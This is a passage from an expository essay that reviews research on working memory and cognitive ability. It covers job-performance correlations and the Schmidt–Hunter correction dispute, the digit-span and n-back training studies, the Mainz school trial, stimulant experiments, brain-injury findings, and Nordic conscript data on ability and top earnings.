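where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If the correlation of 0.25 held all the way up, someone 4.8 SDs above average in memory would be 1.2 SDs above average at chess, or 240 points, and would score about 80% against an average player. With the 0.14 that Burgoyne and colleagues found for fluid intelligence among ranked players, the lead would be about 134 points and the score 68%. Either would be a clear advantage over one opponent, but not over the whole field. Rated players in these studies averaged 2,018, and another 240 points would leave such a player about 350 short of the best, who had 2,607.

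Evidence from ordinary jobs seems to contradict Ericsson. In a 1985 analysis that Mashburn and colleagues cite, McDaniel found that cognitive ability correlated with job performance at 0.35 among workers with up to three years' experience and at 0.44 among those with nine to twelve. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that whether ability still matters after long experience depends on the task. A chess player can learn openings and typical positions, but a sight-reader always has a new page to play. Many jobs keep changing, which makes them more like sight-reading. If they are right, a doubled working memory would stay useful longest in work that never becomes routine, presumably including research.

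### How 0.28 became 0.51

The best-known figure for the link between cognitive ability and job performance is a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. The correlation was higher in professional and managerial jobs (0.58) and lower in unskilled ones (0.23). Employers and psychologists relied on these figures for more than twenty years. Then Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) re-examined the calculation in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and concluded that the average should be about 0.31.

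The 0.51 started out as 0.28. That was the average raw correlation between scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test that the US Employment Service ran, and supervisors' ratings of people in jobs of medium complexity. Hunter then made two corrections. The first was for noise in the ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and Hunter put the reliability of a rating at 0.60, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Dividing by the square root of the reliability gives an estimate of the correlation with noise-free ratings:

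0.28 / √0.60 ≈ 0.36

The second correction was for range restriction. Employers have usually turned away some of the weaker applicants, so the people in a job differ less in ability than the people who applied for it. A standard formula for estimating the correlation among applicants is

corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among workers and U is the SD of applicants' scores divided by the SD of workers' scores. Hunter had no scores for applicants, so he pooled workers from many different jobs and used their spread instead. That gave a U of about 1.5, which takes 0.36 to roughly 0.5.

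Sackett and colleagues accept the first correction but not the second. The employers in these studies had hired people by some method other than the test, such as an interview. This narrows the spread of test scores only if mostly the same people do well in both. For U to reach 1.5, the hiring method would have to correlate with the test at 0.80 or more. The highest correlations that Sackett and colleagues could find between hiring methods were around 0.50, which would usually justify a correction of less than 10%. They therefore left out the second correction, added newer American data and two European meta-analyses, and arrived at 0.31.

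Critics answered that studies of applicants and studies of existing workers produce similar raw correlations, so range restriction must affect both to a similar degree. *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, by Sackett, Berry and colleagues, cites a 1984 review that found average correlations of 0.34 among existing workers, 0.30 among applicants whose employers did not use the test in hiring, and 0.26 among applicants whose employers did. This is the order one would expect if range restriction comes from using a test to hire people.

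They also applied Hunter's method to newer studies of the same test and found that, after a standard adjustment, applicants' scores were only 6% more spread out than workers'. Another group's reanalysis of Hunter's older studies, with the same adjustment, implies a difference of about 16%, or a U of 1.16. Using that U in the formula would raise 0.31 to 0.35. Even this fairly generous correction leaves the figure closer to 0.3 than to 0.5, so Sackett's side seems to have the stronger case about Hunter's number.

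More recent data show even lower correlations. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which Sackett also worked on, covers 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) compared 649 correlations from four periods and found an even steeper fall. At the extremes, ability explained 42.3% of the variation in performance in the old corrected figures and 2.6% in recent ones, equivalent to correlations of 0.65 and 0.16.

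Steel and Fariborzi think recent correlations between ability and job performance are low because employers now ask for degrees, which leaves the applicants for any one job with similar ability. This range restriction can shrink a correlation without changing how much performance rises with each extra point of ability. A person who could hold eight chunks in working memory would be far outside the range of today's applicants. If Steel and Fariborzi are right, the low correlations understate how much that person would stand out.

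The dispute was still going on in September 2025. Critics who had answered Sackett separately in 2023 wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* together (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which reaffirmed the case for using such tests in hiring and admissions.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as good performance. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes report that general mental ability correlates at 0.49 with hands-on tests of job performance, but only at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. In US Army data, they report correlations of 0.65 with soldiering proficiency and 0.15 with a measure derived from ratings. Sackett and colleagues agree that their conclusions apply only to ratings. Supervisors may be judging helpfulness and reliability as well as skill, or they may be poor judges. Either way, a person with an enlarged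 working memory could become much better at the technical part of a job without a supervisor noticing right away.

### What a manager would see

If 100 employees were split into two equal groups by test score, and test scores were unrelated to job performance, each group would contain 25 of the 50 better performers. With a correlation of 0.31, the high-scoring group would contain about 30 of them and the low-scoring group about 20. The split would be about 34 to 16 with a correlation of 0.51, and about 29 to 21 with 0.22. A company that hires thousands of people can profit from differences like these, but a manager with a team of six would probably never notice them.

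Few studies have used working memory tests to predict job performance. Nelson tested 378 support staff working for insurance agents, and Mashburn and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.17 between working memory and supervisors' ratings of the mental side of the job, or 0.24 after correction for noisy ratings. The correlations for general intelligence were slightly higher, at 0.22 and 0.31 after correction. Bosco and colleagues studied 470 bank employees and students and found that tests of working memory and attention control predicted performance with a correlation of 0.35, against 0.33 for a conventional ability test.

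The least believable result is the correlation of 0.90 that Guo and colleagues found between the working memory of 70 railway dispatchers and their supervisors' ratings of them. If the reliability of such ratings is about 0.60, even a perfect predictor would correlate with them at only √0.60, or about 0.77. Unless these supervisors were far more consistent than most, something other than working memory must have raised the correlation.

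Nelson's corrected figure of 0.24 seems a more reasonable basis for a guess. Someone 4.8 SDs above average in working memory would then perform about 1.2 SDs above average, ahead of roughly 88% of colleagues. About one in eight people with such a memory would still be below average at the job. The exact numbers mean little, because they extend a straight line fitted to insurance staff far beyond the working memory of anyone in that group, but they suggest how much performance can depend on other things when the correlation is modest.

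Once general ability is known, working memory seems to add little to the prediction. If working memory and intelligence scores in Nelson's sample correlated at 0.5, intelligence alone would explain 4.8% of the variation in uncorrected ratings, and the two together would explain 5.3%. PsyPost's *General intelligence and a strong work ethic are the best predictors* describes a similar result for other abilities in a study of about 35,000 American graduates who had taken 59 ability tests at school. Almost none of the specific tests improved the prediction of their college grades once general intelligence was included. Working memory is very closely related to general ability, and *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* suggests that one reason for such results is that researchers have mostly tested the narrow abilities closest to general ability.

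A larger working memory could still help someone whose intelligence is already known. If it makes people better at reasoning, comparing people with equal reasoning scores removes that benefit from the comparison. Similarly, *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* finds that employers who drop ability tests from a set of hiring methods generally lose little or no accuracy, but the remaining methods may partly measure ability too. They can include tests of job knowledge, which Sackett and colleagues estimate have a correlation of 0.40 with job performance. People who learn quickly tend to know more about their jobs, so employers who use these tests may still be selecting for ability without testing it directly.

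### Games between people of different ability

Job ratings show little about how abler people do in direct competition with less able ones. For *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (2016), David Gill and Victoria Prowse had nearly 800 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70% of the group's average won a prize. The same three people played ten rounds and saw the results after each one.

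A player who expects the others to choose around 50 should choose about 35, and a player who expects the others to reason that way should choose about 25. If everyone continues this reasoning to the end, they all choose 0. This is the game's equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own number. Students who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence chose lower numbers, reached the equilibrium more often and earned more. They also reasoned further ahead when their opponents were more able, while students with lower scores did not adjust to their opponents.

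That last finding matters because reasoning further ahead is not enough to win the game. If two players choose 50 and 40 and the third chooses 0, the average is 30 and the target is 21, so the player who chose 40 wins. A person who could follow eight steps of reasoning would still have to guess how many steps the others will take. The advantage also disappears once the others learn, because three players who all choose 0 share the prize.

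In other games, ability helps players cooperate to their mutual benefit. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos split players into groups of higher and lower intelligence, and players met only others in their own group. The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by cheating, but both do better over time if they cooperate. Both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation rose until it was nearly universal in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. The difference was largest when players had to give up a quick gain to avoid a later loss.

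In the guessing game, one player's prize is another's loss, so much of the advantage is positional. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain also depends on the partner, and a very able player whose partners keep cheating would gain little from seeing the benefits of cooperation. So the second result is better evidence about a society in which everyone improves than about one person with a doubled memory. Both experiments sorted people by fluid intelligence, not working memory, and lasted only one laboratory session. In business or politics, an abler person could also choose which contests and partnerships to enter.

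### Pressure

Pressure sometimes harms performance most in the people with the most working memory. In *When High-Powered People Fail* (2005), Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr gave undergraduates an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. To judge whether 51 ≡ 19 (mod 4) is true, for example, they had to subtract 19 from 51 and check whether 4 divides the answer exactly. The students did some problems in a relaxed setting and others under pressure, with money at stake, a partner depending on them and a camera recording them.

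Without pressure, students with higher capacity did better on the hardest problems. Under pressure they lost that lead, while students with lower capacity did about as well as before. Beilock and Carr argue that worry uses up working memory, which most hurts the students who had been relying on it. In *From Poor Performance to Success Under Stress* (2007), Beilock and Marci DeCaro found that students with high capacity switched to simpler, less accurate shortcuts under pressure. Students with low capacity used such shortcuts even without pressure.

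Under pressure, high-capacity students lost their advantage but did no worse than the others. If worry takes up two places however large a person's working memory is, someone who can hold eight chunks would still have room for six, more than most people have when calm. If worry takes up a fixed share, or if pressure makes people give up demanding methods altogether, much of the advantage could disappear in an exam or a crisis. Beilock and Carr compared students in the upper and lower halves of an ordinary range, which is too narrow to tell these possibilities apart.

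## What happens when working memory is trained, burdened or damaged

Comparisons between people can't show what would happen if one person's working memory changed, so researchers have also studied the effects of changing it. They have tried to enlarge it with practice, to fill part of it with a second task, and to sharpen thinking with drugs. They have also studied patients with brain injuries. None of these changes comes near doubling general working memory, although one student raised his score on a standard memory test more than tenfold.

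### A span of 80 digits

The student was Steve Faloon, known in the research as SF. The psychologist Anders Ericsson recalls him in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as a thoroughly typical undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. Chase and Ericsson paid him to practise for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for more than two years (*Skilled Memory*, 1980). An experimenter read out random digits, one per second, and SF repeated them in order. After a correct answer the next list was one digit longer, and after a mistake it was one digit shorter. After about 250 hours of practice, his span had risen from 7 digits to about 80.

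For the first four days SF repeated the digits under his breath, as almost everyone does. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth his span jumped, because he had begun to hear the digits as running times. He was a good long-distance runner, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later used ages and dates for groups of digits that couldn't be times. He remembered 896 as a very old man of 89.6, and 1943 as near the end of the Second World War.

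To test whether he depended on this code, Chase and Ericsson gave him lists without running times. His average span fell from 15.9 digits to 12.7. On the first lists of that session, before he found workarounds, it was almost as low as before training. One workaround was to convert 564, which isn't a time, to 6:04 and remember that he had done so. When the lists consisted entirely of running times, his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

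SF was storing most of the digits in long-term memory. In the early weeks he could recall almost nothing after a session, but by the end he could recall more than 90% of the digits he had heard that day. In one experiment he recited the alphabet for 20 seconds between hearing a list and repeating it, which should have erased anything he was only rehearsing. He lost little except the last group of digits. The researchers also stopped him partway through lists and asked what was in his mind. He was holding the latest one to three digits, the group of three or four before them, and whatever he was using to code that group.

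SF's working memory store seems to have stayed the same size. He never coded more than five digits as a unit, and he could rarely keep more than three or four units in order without sorting them into larger groups. After three months of practice with digits, he could still repeat only about six consonants. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, concluded that memory performance seemingly has no limit with the right system. That may be true of digits, but SF's practice didn't help him even with letters.

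Other people can learn the trick. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes a programme from 1987 that trained two adults with average spans to memorise lists of 80 to 90 digits, some read out as slowly as one digit every ten seconds. The two turned digits into historical dates or concrete nouns and imagined these at points along a familiar route. In a later report, Chase and Ericsson proposed that skilled people have a larger working memory in their own field because they can store things in long-term memory and retrieve them almost at once. They also gave a mental calculator and a waiter as examples.

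### Practice that was meant to help with everything

Most people who train working memory hope for transfer, which is improvement on tasks they have not practised. Near transfer is improvement on other working memory tests, and far transfer is improvement on something different, such as reasoning or reading. Chase and Ericsson mention a training study from as early as 1925, in which kindergarten children raised their average digit span from 4.3 to 6.4 over 78 days of practice but lost the gain within five months.

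The modern debate began with a 2008 study by Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) review it and its successors in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*. Jaeggi's participants trained on a task called the dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day, for between 8 and 19 days. They watched a square jump around a grid while listening to a series of letters, and had to notice whenever the position or the letter matched the one a set number of steps earlier. The number of steps increased as they improved. Afterwards they outscored untrained people on a test of fluid intelligence, and those who had trained longer gained more. If eight hours of training could raise scores, a much larger working memory ought to help a great deal.

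But the comparison group in that study had done nothing. People who have trained for weeks may try harder on the final test or expect to do well. In 2012 Chooi and Thompson added groups who trained on a version of the task that never got harder. People given the real training improved at the task by 34% after 8 days and 44% after 20, but they gained no more than the other groups on operation span or fluid intelligence. In 2013 Redick and colleagues compared 20 sessions of the dual n-back with 20 sessions of a visual search task. The dual n-back group's scores fell slightly on six of the eight tests of fluid intelligence. Harrison, Engle and colleagues also found no far transfer that year.

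People often score higher on a test simply because they have taken it before. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, a 2017 trial of six weeks of online training, several test scores rose about as much among people who trained working memory, people who trained processing speed and people who did no training. Without the last two groups for comparison, those rises could have looked like benefits of working memory training.

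*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Compared with people who had done some other activity, trained people gained about 0.8 SD on tasks like the ones they had practised, about 0.3 SD on other working memory tests, and on average less than 0.1 SD on reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic. Gains on these last skills, known as far transfer, tended to appear in trials whose control group did nothing, but not in trials whose control group did another activity. Sala and colleagues later combined several such analyses and, according to *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024), reached the same conclusion about far transfer.

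A likely reason is that most trainees did a milder version of what SF did. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* (2022) suggests that some of the improvement comes from strategies that suit only certain tasks. It also offers a second explanation, that reasoning and reading depend partly on abilities the training doesn't improve. The first explanation implies that working memory capacity never grew, while the second allows that it may have grown a little without helping much, which would give more reason to doubt the benefit of doubling it. The trials can't distinguish between the two explanations very well.

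### A trial in German primary schools

The best evidence for far transfer comes from a trial in Mainz with 572 first-graders aged six and seven, reported in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 15 classes to training and 16 to normal lessons. Every school had at least two classes in the trial, and the researchers randomized within each school, so differences between schools can't explain the results.

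On 25 consecutive school days, the training classes spent about half an hour of the first or second lesson on a commercial program of span tasks that got harder as each child improved. Eight of the ten tasks involved positions and shapes rather than words. The teacher introduced the program like any other topic, and the children didn't know they were in an experiment. They missed 25 lessons, mostly in maths and German, so any gain was beyond what those lessons would have taught them.

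Testers who did not know which classes had trained saw the children before the training and three times after it. The gains, in SDs relative to the children who had normal lessons, were:

| Test | After 4–5 weeks | After 6 months | After 12–13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex span with positions and shapes | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.46 |
| Geometry | no clear gain | 0.24 | 0.38 |
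| Fluid intelligence (a matrix test) | no clear gain | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Reading | no clear gain | no clear gain | 0.23 |
| Avoiding impulsive errors | no clear gain | no clear gain | 0.33 |
| Arithmetic | no clear gain | no clear gain | no clear gain |

Three years after the training, the researchers asked parents which kind of secondary school their child would attend, and 393 answered. Trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to be going to a *Gymnasium*, the academic track that usually leads to university. That is a large effect for five weeks of computer exercises, about half the 32-point gap between untrained children whose mothers had a degree and those whose mothers didn't.

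The size of the wider benefits surprised Berger and colleagues. They think earlier trials missed such benefits by stopping too soon, since most tested people within a few months of training, and the Mainz children showed no clear far transfer at first either. A child who follows a lesson slightly better learns slightly more from it, which makes the next lesson easier, so the gains might build up for years. Young children may also be easier to change than the adults in most other trials. *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory, with No Transfer Effects* (Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka, 2017) found that 42 trained children aged eight to ten improved in working memory but not in intelligence. This need not contradict the Mainz findings, because the 2017 programme had only ten sessions and the Mainz results a month after training were much the same.

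The 16-point estimate is uncertain, however, because the number of classes was small. With a standard error that allows for this, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 30 points. The estimate also seems too large for better working memory alone to explain. From the reported averages, roughly 62% of untrained and 77% of trained children went to a *Gymnasium*. If schools sorted children by a single normally distributed score, that difference would take a shift of about 0.45 SD, which is as large as the gain in working memory. The whole gain would have had to carry through to school placement, as if only working memory decided it. Probably the true effect is smaller, or something else contributed. Berger and colleagues mention that whole classes trained together, so children may have affected each other and their teacher, and they can't rule out that the extra attention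 and the computers helped.

Some of the test results are also statistically weak. The gain in reading is no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests, and the gain in fluid intelligence remains significant under one version of that correction but not a stricter one. The gain in geometry is more robust, and it makes sense that exercises with positions and shapes would help with geometry but not arithmetic. Berger and colleagues estimate that better working memory accounts for half to two thirds of the gains in geometry, reading and fluid intelligence. Even so, the trial needs to be repeated with an equally long follow-up before it can outweigh so many failures.

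The improvement in working memory was also small compared with a doubling. One SD among Cowan's adults was 0.94 chunks, so a gain of 0.43 SD would take a person from about 3.5 chunks to 3.9. On the earlier calculation, doubling means reaching 4.8 SDs above average, a gain about eleven times as large.

### Filling working memory with something else

Experimenters can reduce the working memory people have available by giving them something else to remember, which is much easier than increasing it. In *Cognitive ability and strategic sophistication*, Carpenter, Graham and Wolf (2013) asked 54 students to memorise a seven-digit number before playing games of strategy. They promised each student $5 for recalling it at the end, and 83% did. Another 64 students played without a number to memorise.

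In one of the games, called Hit 15, the student and a computer take turns putting one, two or three chips in a basket, and whoever places the fifteenth chip wins. A player who places the eleventh chip can always win, because the opponent can then get no further than the fourteenth. By the same reasoning, the player should aim to place the seventh chip, and before that the third. The computer played perfectly, so a student had to get every step right to win. 36% of students won when they had no number to remember, and 20% won when they had one. On the easiest version, with only five chips, the share of winners fell from 83% to 65%.

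Across the three versions of the game, remembering the number reduced wins by an average of 0.74 among students who had scored higher on a reasoning test and by 0.26 among the lower scorers. The higher scorers' lead therefore shrank from about 0.85 of a win to about 0.37. In Beilock and Carr's study, students with high working memory capacity similarly lost their lead under pressure.

Carpenter and colleagues also used a guessing game like Gill and Prowse's, with the target set at half the average guess. Each player first marked on a chart what they expected the other 19 to choose, so the researchers could check whether the player's guess was the best reply to those expectations. Players who were holding a number in mind chose worse replies to their own expectations. Their most common mistake was to guess close to the average they expected, without halving it.

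Hagemann and colleagues tried to find out which part of working memory matters by giving 60 students difficult matrix problems, in which they had to find the missing piece of a pattern. A metronome ticked once a second. One group had to say a random digit at each tick, which takes constant attention because people easily fall into patterns. A second group repeatedly counted from one to four, which interferes with silent rehearsal, and a third pressed four keys in a circle. The fourth group only solved the problems. Only saying random digits lowered scores, and it accounted for 15% of the variation in them.

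The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 60 students, replacing the matrix problems with three working memory tests. The second tasks now had a larger effect, explaining 32% to 48% of the variation. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that fluid intelligence depends on working memory but is much more than working memory.

The two results look closer together when expressed in SDs. Saying random digits lowered matrix scores by about 1.0 SD and working memory scores by about 1.1 to 1.6 SDs, so most of the damage seems to have carried over to reasoning. But saying a random digit every second is demanding, and it would probably harm almost any mental work. The result fits the view of Engle's laboratory that control of attention matters more than storage. It is weaker evidence that storage doesn't matter, because counting to four uses very little storage.

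Both experiments show that reducing the working memory people can use makes their reasoning worse, which no correlation could show. But adding working memory might not improve reasoning by as much. Removing half of a computer's memory can slow it greatly, while doubling the memory may make no difference if its programs never needed that much. Hit 15 takes only three steps of reasoning, so someone with room for eight chunks would have little use for the extra space. The extra space might help more on harder problems, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

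### Stimulants

Healthy people sometimes take stimulants to help them think. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave volunteers methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, and asked them to solve knapsack problems. Each problem lists items with weights and values, and the solver has to choose the most valuable selection that stays under a weight limit. Every added item doubles the number of possible selections, so people can't check them all and have to search cleverly.

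On the drugs, people spent longer on each problem and tried more moves, but the value of what they packed fell. Those on methylphenidate took about 50% longer, according to Good Morning America's *'Smart' drugs may backfire when used as cognitive enhancers, study finds*. Participants found the best possible selection about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. In a release carried by Medical Xpress (2023), Bowman said that healthy users may be working harder and taking longer to produce lower-quality work.

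Those who did best on the placebo tended to lose the most, and people in the top quarter for productivity often fell to the bottom quarter on methylphenidate. Part of that is probably chance, because people who do unusually well one day tend to do worse the next time, whatever they take. But chance doesn't explain the fall in the average.

These three drugs don't increase working memory capacity, so the trial didn't test what doubling it would do. It does show that someone can feel more effective and try harder without thinking better.

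### Brain injuries

If working memory is a bottleneck for every kind of thinking, an injury that shrinks it should lower scores on every kind of mental test. Protzko and Colom (2021) used this idea in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability* to compare theories of why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In some theories, all the tests draw on the same few processes, and working memory is an obvious candidate for one of them. In others, different abilities help each other to develop. Protzko and Colom argue that under either kind of theory, damage in one place should impair all sorts of abilities.

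Protzko and Colom found that injuries confined to one area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, usually lower some abilities and leave the others largely alone. They count this as evidence against several popular theories. The finding fits better with a general ability that isn't located in any one process or place. If that view is right, enlarging working memory alone might raise general ability less than the correlations suggest.

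Bowren and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that working memory is a key mechanism of general ability. They studied 402 people with lasting damage to particular parts of the brain and could not statistically separate general ability from working memory in this group. They then mapped which areas of damage were associated with low general ability and used the map to predict the scores of 101 new stroke patients. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.42.

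The two findings may be compatible. Most small injuries could miss the areas that working memory depends on and do only local harm, while the few that hit those areas do wider harm. But an injury rarely removes only one function. Damage that reduces working memory may also cut connections that reasoning needs for other purposes, in which case both abilities would decline even if neither depended on the other. Brain injuries, like the experiments with second tasks, also show only what happens when people lose capacity.

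### Notes and screens

Anyone with a pencil already has far more storage than a doubled working memory would provide. To multiply 847 by 396 in your head, you have to work out three long intermediate results and remember each one while you calculate the next. On paper, you never need to hold more than a couple of digits and a carry in mind. A person who could hold eight items at once might manage the multiplication unaided, but nearly everyone can do it with a pencil. A programmer with the relevant code open in two windows or a lawyer with a list of dates gets the same kind of help. When a task divides into steps, notes provide most of the benefit of a larger working memory.

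Notes help less when a person has to see how several things relate. In Hagemann's experiment, the matrix problem stayed on the screen, and scores still fell when another task took up people's attention. Halford's participants could see the graphs but did no better than chance once five variables interacted. A chess player can see every piece on the board, but not the position five moves ahead. Reading a note also takes time, and a person has to know which note to read.

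Memory tests don't allow notes, so a gap in test scores may overstate the gap in work done with notes. Studies of job performance avoid this problem because the insurance staff and bank employees in them had paper and computers. The modest correlations in those studies therefore already measure how much working memory matters to people with ordinary aids.

### Small gains and a real doubling

The failure of most training trials is good evidence that a few weeks of practice won't make people cleverer. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a larger working memory, because the trials hardly enlarged anyone's. The average gain on untrained working memory tests was 0.3 SD, or less than a third of a chunk for Cowan's adults, and part of that may have been strategy. That gain should have added about 0.2 SD of fluid intelligence if each SD of working memory added 0.7 SD, or 0.09 SD if each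 added only 0.3 SD. The combined trials found less than 0.1 SD, which is evidence against the higher figure, at least over a few weeks, but not against the lower one. A single trial could hardly settle the question, since it would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 SD.

The same arithmetic gives a rough range for the effect of doubling working memory, a gain of 4.8 SDs. If the relationship is linear, a gain in reasoning of less than 0.1 SD for 0.3 SD of working memory implies an IQ of at most about 124 after a doubling. The Mainz children gained 0.24 SD on the matrix test for roughly 0.43 SD of working memory, which implies about 140. These figures fall within or close to the range of 122 to 150 estimated earlier from the correlations. But they assume a gain in working memory more than ten times the measured ones, and the relationship may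 not be linear.

Extrapolating from small gains in working memory to a doubling could give an estimate that is too high or too low. It would be too high if the benefits shrink once a person can hold enough for the problems they usually meet. It would be too low if small gains do little but whole extra chunks do a lot. In Shockley's combination model, a person who can hold four ideas can never make an invention that requires five, and an extra third of a chunk doesn't change that. The benefits may also take time to appear. The Mainz children showed no clear gain in reasoning until six months after the training. Someone who suddenly had room for eight chunks might do no better on a test that week, and the test would be a poor guide to what they could do ten years later.

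## Cognitive ability, earnings and high positions in national records

For decades, Sweden, Finland and Norway called up almost every young man for military service and tested his reasoning. Researchers can link those scores to tax records and see who became rich, ran companies or entered parliament. These men's abilities differed naturally, and nobody has followed people with enlarged working memories through a career.

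The tests measured general cognitive ability rather than working memory, and hardly any women took them. More able men also differed from others in their families, schooling and personalities, so the records don't directly show the effect of raising a person's ability. But the records cover the rich and powerful far better than any other source.

### Conscripts and tax records

Surveys usually miss people with very high incomes (Linköping University, 2023), and those they reach may misremember what they earned. Tax records avoid both problems. The Swedish records used in *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (2026) run from 1968 to 2020, so researchers can average a man's pay over a decade instead of relying on one good or bad year.

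The tests also have advantages. Conscripts had to take them, so the results don't depend on volunteers, who tend to be unusual people. *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution* notes that a Swede could not get out of military service by scoring low, which removes one reason to fail on purpose. Men took the tests at about 18 or 19, before university and work, so a good career can't have raised their scores.

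The Swedish test had four parts, covering reasoning, vocabulary, technical comprehension and picturing how a flat piece of metal would fold. Norway used three timed tests of arithmetic, word similarities and figures, according to *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*. *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (2021) compares the arithmetic and word tests to parts of the Wechsler intelligence test, and the figures test to Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence. The Finnish test had 40 questions each on matrices, words and arithmetic.

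All three armies summarised the results on a scale from one to nine, with an average of five and an SD of two. The scale is too coarse to measure extreme ability. Everyone more than 1.75 SDs above average gets a nine, so men with IQs of 127 and 170 get the same score.

### Two curves for top earners

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,387 Swedish men. They averaged each man's wages over 11 years centred on the age of 40, then calculated the average ability of men at each level of pay. Ability rose strongly with pay across most of the range, but levelled off above about €60,000 a year, at roughly one standard deviation above average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although Linköping University reports that they earned twice as much as men in the top 2–3%.

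Occupational prestige followed a similar but weaker pattern. Hedrih (2023), in *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, judges and members of parliament had nothing to do with their cognitive ability. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), the researchers explain high pay as probably owing a lot to luck, along with the social environment a person is born into.

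A year later, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) reported the opposite pattern in *Steeper at the Top*, which covers more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, the top 1% of earners scored about one SD higher than men with median earnings, who scored about half an SD higher than the bottom 1%. Ability rose fastest with earnings at the very top, where almost no one had the lowest test scores.

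An earlier draft that covered only Finland, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), found that men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile of ability. The average was the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings and the 80th for the top 1%. Of that top 1%, 29% scored a nine on the test. In Sweden, the share scoring a nine was flat between the 90th and 97th percentiles of pay and fell steeply above that.

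Below the 90th percentile of earnings, the Swedish and Finnish curves for cognitive ability look almost the same, and both put the top 1% of earners about one SD above average in ability. In Finland the top 1% seem to score around 0.4 SD higher than people at the 90th percentile, while in Sweden there is no gap.

### Possible reasons for the difference

The Swedish and Finnish studies used similar data:

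| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the main analysis | 59,387 | about 336,000 with a test score and all 11 years of earnings |
| Share of men tested | about 94% | about 80% |
| Time of the test | before military service | in the first weeks of service |
| Earnings | wages, averaged over 11 years centred on age 40 | wages and business income, averaged over ages 35 to 45 |
| Very high wages | full amounts | wages in each year's top 1% replaced by one typical figure |

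Some of these differences can't explain the dispute. Top-coding, which replaces the highest wages with a single figure, makes it harder to tell the very highest earners from other high earners, so it should flatten the Finnish curve at the top, not steepen it. Leaving out business income or replacing the nine-point scale with more precise scores made little difference to Terviö's results.

The blogger persistentruminator suggests in *IQ & Income* that career stage matters. Swedish men's ability seemed to keep rising with pay 20 years into their careers, but not ten years in. Career stage may matter, but it doesn't explain why the two studies' main results differ, because both averaged earnings over the same ages.

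Chance could explain the slight dip among the top 1% in Sweden, a group of only about 590 men. But it is unlikely to explain why Sweden lacks the rise seen in Finland, because the average for that many men should be accurate to within about 0.1 SD, and Finland's rise was several times larger than that.

The Swedish sample may be unusual, though. According to the description quoted in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), the researchers started with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003 and kept those with a compulsory test score and 11 years of records around the age of 40. Some of them took the test between 1971 and 1977, so they were at least 32 in 1991. If the sample contains many men who started work late because they had studied for a long time, its well-paid men might have been more similar in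 ability than well-paid Swedes in general. This is a guess, but it would produce range restriction in the disputed part of the curve.

Terviö considers other explanations. Some Swedes who later earned a great deal may not have tried on the test, but this would explain the result only if they tried less than men who later earned a little less, and if this happened only in Sweden. The two countries may also distinguish wages from capital income differently, which would matter most at the top. If Sweden's most able rich men take more of their income as dividends, they would rank too low by wages.

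The Swedish and Finnish economies might also differ. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found that pay in Swedish finance had risen enormously even though the people working there had not become more talented. An industry like that could fill the top 1% of earners with people who are no more able than those just below them. But finance pays well in other countries too, and Terviö could not think of a mechanism that would work in Sweden but not in Finland.

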